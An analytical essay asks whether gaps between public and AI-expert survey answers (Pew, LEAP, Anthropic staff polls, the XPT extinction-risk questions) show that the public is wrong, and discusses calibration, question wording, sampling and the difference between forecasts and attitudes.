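# Whether gaps between public and expert beliefs about AI show that the public is wrong

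## The argument from disagreement to public error

Pollsters regularly find that the public and specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) expect different things of it. In August 2026, 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reported both figures for Anthropic in *The AI expectations gap*. A common interpretation is that the public has not kept up. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Matt Shumer (2026), who runs an AI start-up, called the gap between public perception and reality "enormous" and attributed it to outdated experience. Shumer argued that people had tried ChatGPT in 2023 and given up on it, or were using free versions that Shumer judged to be over a year behind the paid ones.

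Shumer may be right, but a gap between public and expert answers doesn't show that the public is wrong without further assumptions. The same gap could exist if the public were wrong, if the experts were wrong, or if both were. On some questions, it could exist even if nobody were wrong.

It also depends on who is in each group. The public means people surveyed without regard to expertise, usually US adults. For the Nobel question, the polling firm Morning Consult interviewed 10,980 of them, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The definition of an AI expert varies by survey. Sacher and colleagues surveyed Anthropic employees, while the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed authors and presenters at AI conferences. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, includes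 highly cited computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. It also includes superforecasters, who have been among the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, and usually have no special knowledge of AI.

### What the inference assumes

To get from "the public and the experts disagree" to "the public is wrong", four premises have to hold.

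1. Both groups answered the same question.
2. The question has a right answer.
3. The experts are likelier than the public to be near that answer.
4. Nothing else explains the gap better, such as either group's interests or values, or who chose to respond.

People who are asked a question in the same words may still be answering different questions. In the surveys that Sacher and colleagues reported, more than half of Anthropic's staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of what they now do at work, while only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. The staff were judging jobs at an AI company, while the US workers were judging jobs such as nursing or roofing. Everyone could be right about their own job, in which case the gap reflects a difference between jobs rather than a disagreement about AI.

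Whether a question has a right answer depends a good deal on how carefully it is worded. Two people may disagree, for example, about whether a discovery is "Nobel-level". Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), point out that when a question is ambiguous, forecasters with opposite views can each claim afterwards that they were right. LEAP's organisers therefore write in advance the criteria for settling each question and show them to respondents. In spring 2026 they asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A benchmark will eventually show which forecast was closest.

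Experts' advantage on questions about AI should not be taken for granted, though knowledge of AI ought to help and sometimes does. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems of a kind that might take a PhD student several days. When Murphy and colleagues asked in 2025 what score AI would reach on it by 2030, the median expert said 75% and the median member of the public said 50%. In 2026 the model Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, had meanwhile corrected many faulty problems, which raised scores, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Still, the experts' median was closer, and AI shot past both medians years before 2030.

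Building AI and predicting its course are different skills, though. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers-advice organisation, notes that a researcher can publish papers on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought that AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems, but they also need to raise money, which could bias their forecasts. None of this shows that the public forecasts better than experts. The premise requires only that experts forecast better than the public, which they could do even if they forecast badly. But the evidence for that has to come from their track record, not their job titles.

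The last premise is the easiest to forget because it concerns explanations that the survey didn't include. Anthropic's staff work for a firm whose prospects improve if the answer to the Nobel question is yes. They also chose to work there, and people who expect little of AI presumably apply less often. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes its expert results as representative only of the experts who responded. Male experts in that sample were much more positive about AI than female experts, so a different mix of men and women would have changed the expert figure even if no expert had changed their mind. Both experts and members of the public may also answer with what they want to happen rather than what they expect. Murphy and colleagues list this as a known weakness of such surveys, and LEAP tries to counter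 it by paying respondents according to their accuracy.

Carelessness among the public could also explain the gap, but there is some evidence against this. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast poorly, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other. If inattention or confusion had led the public to forecast slower progress, the better forecasters should have been closer to the experts.

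### Forecasts, attitudes and value judgements

Reports on these surveys tend to call everything a respondent says a belief. At least three different things go under that name.

A forecast is a probability or quantity for a future event that somebody can later check. A predicted year for AI to manage eight-hour software tasks is a forecast. An attitude is a judgement that something is good or bad, or a feeling of hope or worry about it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites a recent Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. No later event could make those respondents' concern true or false. A value judgement concerns what matters or what people ought to do, such as whether faster drug discovery is worth the loss of some occupations or whether a town should accept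 a data centre.

Only a forecast can be wrong in the sense that events turn out differently. Some philosophers hold that value judgements are also true or false, and they may be right, but no poll of AI specialists would settle which judgements are true.

The best-known gap falls between these categories. Pew asked whether AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 56% of experts but 17% of the public said that it would. Murphy and colleagues observe that the question, though worded as a prediction, has no measurable outcome attached, and it is hard to see what that outcome could be. Two people could agree on every fact about the year 2044, including who lost work and who was cured of which disease, and still disagree about whether AI's effect had been positive.

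LEAP asked the same groups both sorts of question in its spring 2026 survey. The public's median date for the eight-hour tasks was seven years later than the experts'. 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the country to be positive. Time will settle the disagreement about the tasks, but it may not help settle the one about the overall effect.

Attitudes can depend on factual beliefs. Someone may dread AI because of a mistaken idea about what it can do, and would stop if they learned better. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) separates "doubters", who know AI as a glitchy chatbot, from "resisters", who understand it, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. More information might change the doubters' attitudes, but the resisters already have it. A survey question about concern and excitement can group both together, so a pollster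 who wants to know whether the public is mistaken has to ask separately what people predict will happen.

### Four meanings of "error"

Even when a question asks for a forecast with a clear outcome, "the public is wrong" can mean four things. People may hold a false belief, for example that no AI can write a working program. Their probabilities may be badly calibrated. They may have drawn a conclusion that their own evidence does not support, whether or not it turns out to be true. Or they may lack information that the experts have.

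A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance should occur. Judging calibration therefore takes many forecasts. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027, and the public's answer was similar. Such a solution by then counts against that estimate but cannot by itself show bad calibration, because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

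The usual way to grade a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honesty. A person who thinks an event is 80% likely expects an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they exaggerate and say 100%, they expect a worse score of 0.20. LEAP pays its respondents by rules that also reward honesty. Some newer results use the Brier Index, which rescales the score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always forecasting 50% earns 50% on this index and perfect foresight earns 100%.

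The public and experts can both be well calibrated and still differ widely. Suppose experts give a probability of 80% to 50 events, of which 40 happen, and 20% to another 50, of which 10 happen. The public cannot tell the two sets apart and gives 50% to all 100 events. Half of them happen, so the public is perfectly calibrated, as are the experts, yet the two groups differ by 30 points on every event. The experts' average Brier score is 0.16 and the public's is 0.25, where lower is better. The experts' extra information accounts for the whole difference, but someone who looked only at the gap might have blamed the public's judgement.

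A real question about FrontierMath shows the same separation. A respondent who gave the public's median answer, 50% by 2030, and knows little about how companies train AI models lacks information. But LEAP asks for the value that respondents think the result is as likely to exceed as to fall below, so this respondent had allowed an even chance of a higher score, and a score of 87% contradicts nothing they believed. One answer is almost no evidence about their calibration, and the middle of the scale was a defensible guess for somebody who had only a short description of the test. Only one of the four faults, lack of information, therefore applies to them. Someone who became certain that AI would pass 80% after reading a single excited post has a different fault, because the belief was true but the evidence did not support the certainty.

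Shumer's complaint is the mild one. He tells readers who tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 and were unimpressed that they were right at the time, so he faults their outdated evidence, not their reasoning. A result from Sacher and colleagues points in a similar direction. Among both US workers and Anthropic staff, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in the two groups. This is only a correlation between answers, but it suggests that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs.

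### The same argument with the roles exchanged

Many people draw the opposite conclusion from the gap, that the experts are wrong. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* responded to the experts' optimism about jobs with "they would say that, wouldn't they?" and compared the experts to a health tonic salesman.

This version needs the same four premises. Both groups must have answered the same question, the question must have a right answer, the public must be more likely to be close to it, and there must be no better explanation for the gap. The tonic joke bears only on the last premise. It gives a reason why experts might be optimistic even if optimism were unwarranted, which weakens their testimony but doesn't show that they are wrong. The argument still needs a reason to think the public is closer to the truth. That is plausible on some questions,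 since a roofer knows more than an AI engineer about what roofing involves, but it was false on the FrontierMath question.

Experts are not always more optimistic about AI than the public. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of those who build it worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. An appeal to expert opinion can therefore suggest that the public is too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough, depending on which experts are consulted and on which question. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, blamed the public backlash on a negative story spread by "doomers". Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* replied that many industry leaders have talked at length about AI causing human extinction.

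## Where the public and AI experts differ, and where they agree

Two research projects have put the same questions to large samples of the public and of AI experts. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked mostly about attitudes, while LEAP asks mostly for forecasts. On average, the public is more pessimistic than the experts in Pew's results and expects slower progress in LEAP's, but many questions in each project don't fit the pattern.

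### Hopes and worries

Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The adults belong to a standing panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random, which gives nearly every US adult a chance of selection. To find experts, McClain and colleagues at Pew listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, on subjects from technical research to business, policy and ethics, and surveyed those who lived in the United States. Pew weighted the public's answers to match the adult population. It couldn't weight the experts' answers because there are no agreed figures on who works in AI, so the expert percentages count each reply equally.

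Pew Research Center published the results in April 2025. The ones below come from McClain and colleagues and a later chapter of the same study, *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*.

| Answer | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI is very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
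| AI will be good for the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will be good for the news people get | 18% | 10% |
| AI will be good for elections | 11% | 9% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Worried more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

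Only about half of the 39-point gap in the first row comes from greater pessimism among the public, 35% of whom expected a negative effect on the country, against 15% of experts. The rest comes from people who expected good and bad in equal measure (33% against 23%) or who were not sure (16% against 6%). A third of the public was also unsure whether AI would help or harm them personally, and it would be odd to call that answer mistaken.

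In the table, the public and experts differ most about AI's benefits and agree mostly about its harms. Experts were somewhat more likely than the public to expect AI to damage elections (61% against 50%) and the news (56% against 51%). Majorities of both the public (62%) and experts (53%) had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Most experts also feared that regulation would be too weak, so their optimism is a poor argument for leaving AI companies alone.

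On some questions, however, the public was more pessimistic than experts. Among the public, 57% were highly concerned that AI would lead to less connection between people, compared with 37% of experts, and 35% expected AI to cause major harm to humans, compared with 20% of experts.

How optimistic experts appear also depends on which experts respond. In Pew's sample, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Among the public, the figures were 22% for men and 12% for women, so female experts were closer to men in the public than to male experts. Experts' trust in companies also varied by employer, with 60% of those at universities having little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business.

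A smaller, mostly European survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), found even more pessimistic experts. It compared 2025 answers from 76 practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI) with those from 212 members of the public. Of the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and 77% thought its long-term effect would be. Among practitioners, the figures were 46% and 51%. Only 33% of the practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term effect, compared with 56% of Pew's expert sample.

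Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university mailing lists, social media and a website for exchanging survey responses, and 30% of their public sample worked in technology outside AI. Their percentages are therefore poor estimates for Europeans in general. The direction of the gap is more believable because Pew found a gap in the same direction with a much better sample of the public.

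Loakman and Lin also asked whether companies should be able to train AI on publicly available data without explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against it and 4% were in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners. Knowing how a model learns from text does not settle whether its makers should have asked the writer first. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners also have something to gain, because easier access to data can speed up their research and advance their careers.

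### Forecasts of AI progress

LEAP's first three surveys drew answers from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Most of the public had taken part in earlier studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, some of which lasted weeks, so they were probably more used to forecasting than most Americans. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, and the median expert spent 44.

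Murphy and colleagues asked about several dates for most topics. Where the answer was a quantity, they usually asked for low, middle and high estimates, which the respondent gave a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being too high. This produced 68 forecasts from the 14 questions on which a different answer clearly meant more or less AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of these forecasts and more in 21%. The difference was not statistically significant in the remaining 9%.

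These 68 disagreements overlap. A person who doubts that driverless cars will spread by 2027 will usually have doubts about 2030 as well, and one doubt can lower six forecasts at once. The count still shows which way the public leans.

The median expert, for example, expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. One estimate put the share at about 4% in late 2024, so both groups foresaw a large rise. The median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 12%. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was 8%, so the public's forecast was lower than the AI experts' but higher than that of the people with the best forecasting records.

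Comparing medians also makes the groups look more separate than they are. On driverless trips a quarter of the experts answered 10% or less, and a quarter of the public answered 29% or more. Murphy and colleagues measure the overlap with a statistic called Cliff's delta. Imagine drawing one expert and one member of the public at random, many times over. Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which the expert gives the higher forecast, minus the share in which the member of the public does. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to be higher, and a value of 1 means that every expert is above every member of the public. For driverless trips in 2030 it was 0.26. Across all the forecasts about AI progress it was 0.16, which, leaving ties aside, corresponds to the expert expecting more progress in 58 pairs out of 100 and the member of the public in 42:

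0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16

Knowing that someone is an AI expert therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether they expect more progress than a random member of the public.

The public was also more divided than its median suggests. The spread of a group's forecasts combines each person's doubt about their own answer with disagreement between people. Individual doubt made up 49% of the spread among experts but only 37% among the public, so disagreement accounted for a larger share of the public's spread.

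Some of the cases in which the public expected more progress than the experts don't look like noise. The public expected drugs discovered with AI to account for 2.5% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2027, while the experts expected 1.6%. For 2040, the public expected 15% and the experts 25%. The public seems to have expected an earlier start and slower growth. It also gave slightly more weight than the experts did to the fastest of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 (26% against 23%).

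The gap on software also depends on how far ahead people are forecasting. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of that year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median member of the public said 3 hours. But the public's median date for eight-hour tasks was seven years later than the experts'. Both groups knew that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, which may have kept their short-range answers close, but they evidently disagreed about how quickly it would keep rising.

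### Slower progress and worse consequences

On average, the public expects less of AI than experts do and views it less favorably. These two attitudes can seem contradictory, since a technology that has little effect should also do little damage.

It need not be one. Many of AI's benefits depend on systems better than today's, while some of its harms do not. Finding a cure for a stubborn disease may take several more years of progress, but a fake video of a politician takes none. Suppose two people agree that AI will do 2 units of harm whatever happens, and that it will bring 1 unit of benefit if progress is slow and 5 if it is fast. One of them gives fast progress a 50% chance and the other 20%. Their expected balances are:

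- 50% chance of fast progress: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 − 2 = +1
- 20% chance of fast progress: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 − 2 = −0.2

Two people with the same values and the same view of AI's dangers can still disagree about whether it will do more good than harm if they expect progress at different speeds. Pew's results fit this pattern somewhat, since the public and experts differ widely on productivity and medicine but hardly at all on misinformation. If this explains the public's pessimism, the disagreement is largely about the speed of progress, and events will show which group was closer.

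The explanation works only for harms that don't grow as AI improves. Some harms plainly could grow, and people who expect slow progress should worry about those less than experts do. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts for one such harm, which LEAP collected in May and June 2026. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%.

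In LEAP's survey, the public thought an AI disaster only about half as likely as experts did, so "alarmist" is a poor word for the public's view. Pew did find that more of the public than of the experts expected "major harm to humans". But Pew counted the people who expected such harm and left each of them to define it, while LEAP took the median probability of an event it had defined in advance. LEAP's fifty deaths is a low threshold for a technology that may run hospitals and power grids for 25 years, and an expert could think such an accident likely without regarding it as major harm to humanity. The two projects also surveyed different experts.

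"Complacent" also describes the public poorly. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The public also does not always expect less of the technology than experts do. In Pew's survey, 40% of the public thought AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of the experts called that unlikely.

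Low expectations and gloom can also go together because people judge AI's effect on society separately from its effect on them. In the October poll, 57% said that AI was bad for society, but 50% said that it was good for them personally. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a similar split about work in a September poll, where more workers thought that AI would make their own jobs easier than harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Somebody can find a chatbot useful and still worry about what AI will do to the country without contradicting themselves.

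It is also possible that few individuals hold both views. A group can have a late median date because of some people and a low share of optimists because of others. Sacher and colleagues found a hint of this, at least on jobs, since people who expected AI to do more of their own work also tended to expect higher unemployment. "The public" may thus be an average of some people who doubt that AI will get much better and others who are afraid that it will. Testing this would require comparing each respondent's forecasts with the same person's attitudes, which the published averages do not allow.

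The two groups also agree about relationships. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with only 50.9% of superforecasters. In the same survey, experts were much more likely than the public to expect AI to make people better at solving problems (72.7% against 48.6%) and at making difficult decisions (58.3% against 36.9%).

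### A forecast with almost no gap

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues whether a machine could ever have subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined this as having a point of view of one's own, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain.

Some respondents gave a probability for fixed dates, and others named the year by which the probability would reach a fixed level. The medians were close together either way.

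| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has subjective experience now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two versions of the question, they found no significant difference between the groups' median forecasts. But respondents who had to name a year could not answer "never", which probably made their dates earlier. When asked separately about "never", the public gave it a median probability of 25% and the researchers 10%. Opinions within each group also varied enormously, so the similar medians do not show a consensus. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, though the email had told them nothing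 about the survey's topic except that it was AI.

Agreement between the public and AI experts also doesn't show that either group is right. There is no accepted test for subjective experience in a machine, and AI researchers are not specialists in consciousness.

The same respondents disagreed about what to do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, compared with 17% of the researchers. Similarly, 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers. The two groups had nearly the same timelines, so timelines can hardly explain the disagreement. Another factual belief may explain part of it, since 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. But that 13-point gap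 is smaller than the gaps on policy, so the groups may also differ in how much risk they accept or how far they trust developers.

Loakman and Lin found a wider gap when they asked whether AI is capable of thinking and being conscious. The public was more sceptical than practitioners, averaging 1.4 against 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was full agreement. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, however, the public gave present-day AI a slightly higher chance of having experiences than the researchers did. The direction of a small gap can change with the sample and the question.

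### Whether the gap has widened

Several polls in 2026 found Americans growing more negative about AI, though the size of the shift depended on the question. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reported a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that nearly four in ten people in a Gallup poll with Bentley University said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. Attitudes in the Gallup series had been improving for two years until then.

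These polls differ by some 15 points on similar-sounding questions, so it is safer to compare each pollster's results only with its own earlier ones. The share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed between 2024 (51%) and June 2026 (52%), according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It was 37% in 2021, and most of the rise came in the first two years. But concern among adults under 30 has kept climbing and reached 55% in 2026, a majority for the first time.

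Growing public pessimism about AI widens the gap with experts only if experts have not become more pessimistic too. Pew's 2026 survey covered only the public, so its gap, 56% of experts to 17% of the public, dates from 2024. LEAP's figures on the same subject from spring 2026, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public, show a gap less than half as large. This is more likely because LEAP's experienced survey-takers were never as pessimistic as Pew's random sample than because the gap has narrowed. The expert figures are almost identical, so a narrowing would require the public to have become more optimistic, while the 2026 polls show the opposite.

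LEAP has followed the same people over time on one question, AI's impact on society by 2040. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7, "technology of the decade", electricity at level 8, "technology of the century", and agriculture at level 9, "technology of the millennium". Respondents spread their probability over the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculates an expected level from their answers. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the averages were:

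| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over nine months, experts and superforecasters moved further from the public on how much AI will matter. The gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 of a level, and the gap between the superforecasters and the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. Nearly all of the movement came from the experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters moved the most, and as a group they have no stake in the AI industry, so it is harder to attribute the change to salesmanship. The shift was still modest, and most participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

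A higher level on the scale means a bigger impact, which could be good or bad. An expert whose answer rose from 8 to 9 might have become more hopeful, more frightened or both.

On how fast AI should develop, some of the industry's leaders have moved closer to the public. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from autumn 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. By then the heads of companies building the most advanced models were also calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. The public's position was also moderate. In the September poll that CBS News reported, most people wanted development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop. In May, two-thirds had doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used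 appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

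## How wording and sampling change the public's answers

If the public's answer depends heavily on how a pollster asks, the gap between the public and experts does too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters forecast and debated threats to humanity. The institute also put the same questions to several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Their median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

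The institute then went back to the same people. This time it showed them eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities, such as being struck by lightning, and asked for a chance of "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the experiment in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The drops are enormous:

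- any cause: 5% is 1 in 20, and 15,000,000 ÷ 20 = 750,000 times lower
- AI: 2% is 1 in 50, and 30,000,000 ÷ 50 = 600,000 times lower

The public's answer for AI was 2% when given as a percentage, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. A reader who saw only the percentages could have reported that the public roughly agreed with the specialists, but one who saw only the odds could have reported that the public saw practically no danger.

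### Why the number moved

The institute changed both the format of the answer and the examples beside it, and the respondents had already answered once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

The percentage format may have pushed the first answers up. On a scale from 0 to 100, somebody who thinks extinction very unlikely will tend to write 1, 2 or 5, because few people use the numbers between 0 and 1. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that people mostly meet percentages in contexts like elections, and odds in contexts like lotteries. To that reader, 0.1% sounded low and "1 in a thousand" sounded high, though they are the same. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) supports this intuition, reporting that people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than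 a chance of 1 in 20. Someone who wants to say "hardly any risk" would then have to give a lower probability in odds than in percentages. This effect alone seems unlikely to produce a factor of 750,000.

The examples probably had a large effect on people's answers. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list in later surveys, several respondents gave the lowest probability still on it. Karger thought they may have been badly calibrated, or may have been trying to say that the risk was very low.

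People are also unfamiliar with small probabilities. Karger thinks those who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Morris, writing with the institute, says people usually treat a tiny chance as zero but greatly overestimate it once somebody asks them to think about it.

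The respondents who chose the lowest number on every list seem to have believed that extinction was less likely than any option they were shown, but they didn't have a number for it. Neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million records that belief well, and there is little support for a claim that the public rates the danger at some multiple or fraction of the experts' figure.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) uses the experiment to argue against the institute's later work on AI. Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report who was not speaking for the institute, replied that framing matters in every survey, but that this case was mainly a problem of measuring low probabilities. The distinction is fair for questions with larger percentages, such as the share of work hours that AI will assist with. The public expects 10% and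 experts expect 18%. Both groups know percentages of that size from daily life, and there is no room for an error by a factor of 750,000. The distinction does not resolve the problem for extinction forecasts, which are low and which people often quote.

The institute has been looking for better ways to ask. One project, led by Pavel Atanasov, uses events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, to see which question format produces the most accurate answers. In 2024 Karger said that some formats had produced more accurate answers, but that the study had only a few hundred participants and the result might not hold up. Murphy said in 2025 that LEAP was also testing its own questions for framing effects.

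### Wording in LEAP and Pew

LEAP's questions have also drawn criticism at ordinary probabilities. Bouchard mainly objected to a question that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Even the slow scenario had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots making coffee in some homes. No scenario described AI making no further progress. Bouchard argued that the list could lead people to expect more progress. Murphy replied that respondents had to pick the scenario that best matched their view, so "slow" covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

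The institute also made an error that was easier to establish. It asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of panelists to choose "slow" will enter 30 however confident they are in that forecast. The institute corrected its report in December 2025. The figures for rapid progress, 26% from the public and 23% from the experts, are therefore predicted shares of the panelists' votes, and the difference between them does not establish that the public thought rapid progress more likely.

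Background information can also influence answers. For the question about work hours, Murphy and colleagues gave respondents a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of a paper whose later version implied about 4%. Everyone saw the same figure, so it could not have created the gap between the public and experts by itself. But people who know little else about AI at work have more reason to stay near that figure, which may have held the public's forecast down more than the experts'. Forecasters interpreted another question, about AI in school lessons, in opposite ways, and Murphy and colleagues dropped the question from their analysis. LEAP collects written reasons along with forecasts, which makes such misreadings easier to catch than in an ordinary poll.

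LEAP tries to prevent misunderstanding with long definitions. Pew researcher Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that Pew instead keeps its questions at a "broad attitudinal level" and avoids jargon, with people in mind like a retired aunt who might ask what "data" means. Almost anyone can answer a Pew question, but each person has to decide what a "positive" effect on the country would be. LEAP's questions are less open to interpretation, but they require respondents who will read them.

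### Answers from people with no opinion

Long before pollsters asked about AI, political scientists found that people often give unstable answers to survey questions. Philip Converse studied surveys in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times between 1956 and 1960. On some questions, many people's answers changed seemingly at random between interviews. Converse concluded that these people had no real opinion and had made one up because an interviewer wanted it. He called such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen instead blamed vague questions for much of the instability, and John Zaller argued that most people have several relevant thoughts, often conflicting, and answer from whichever ones are on their mind that day.

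Non-attitudes are hard to see in a poll's totals. Suppose that 60 people in 100 have a view of AI, 12 favourable and 48 unfavourable, and the other 40 choose between the two answers at random. The poll will show about 12 + 20 = 32% in favour. A repeat the next year will show about 32% again, which will look like a settled minority opinion even though most of the favourable answers were chosen at random.

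To detect this, researchers have to survey the same people repeatedly. LEAP does, and its public participants' average forecast of AI's impact on society hardly changed in nine months. But an average can stay the same because nobody changed their answer or because people's changes cancelled out, so it doesn't show how firmly individuals hold their views.

Pollsters can reduce the number of invented opinions by offering "not sure" as an answer. About a third of the members of the public Pew surveyed chose it when asked whether AI would help or harm them personally. According to the notes in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025), some questions offered the option and others did not. Without it, online respondents with no view had to pick an answer or skip the question, and Pew combined phone respondents who said they didn't know with those who refused to answer. So a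 question with few missing answers may still have had many unsure respondents.

However, uncertainty does not explain away Pew's best-known gap. The table shows the recalculated share who expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, based on the percentages that McClain and colleagues published.

| Answers counted | AI experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 17% | 39 |
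| All except "not sure" | 60% | 20% | 40 |
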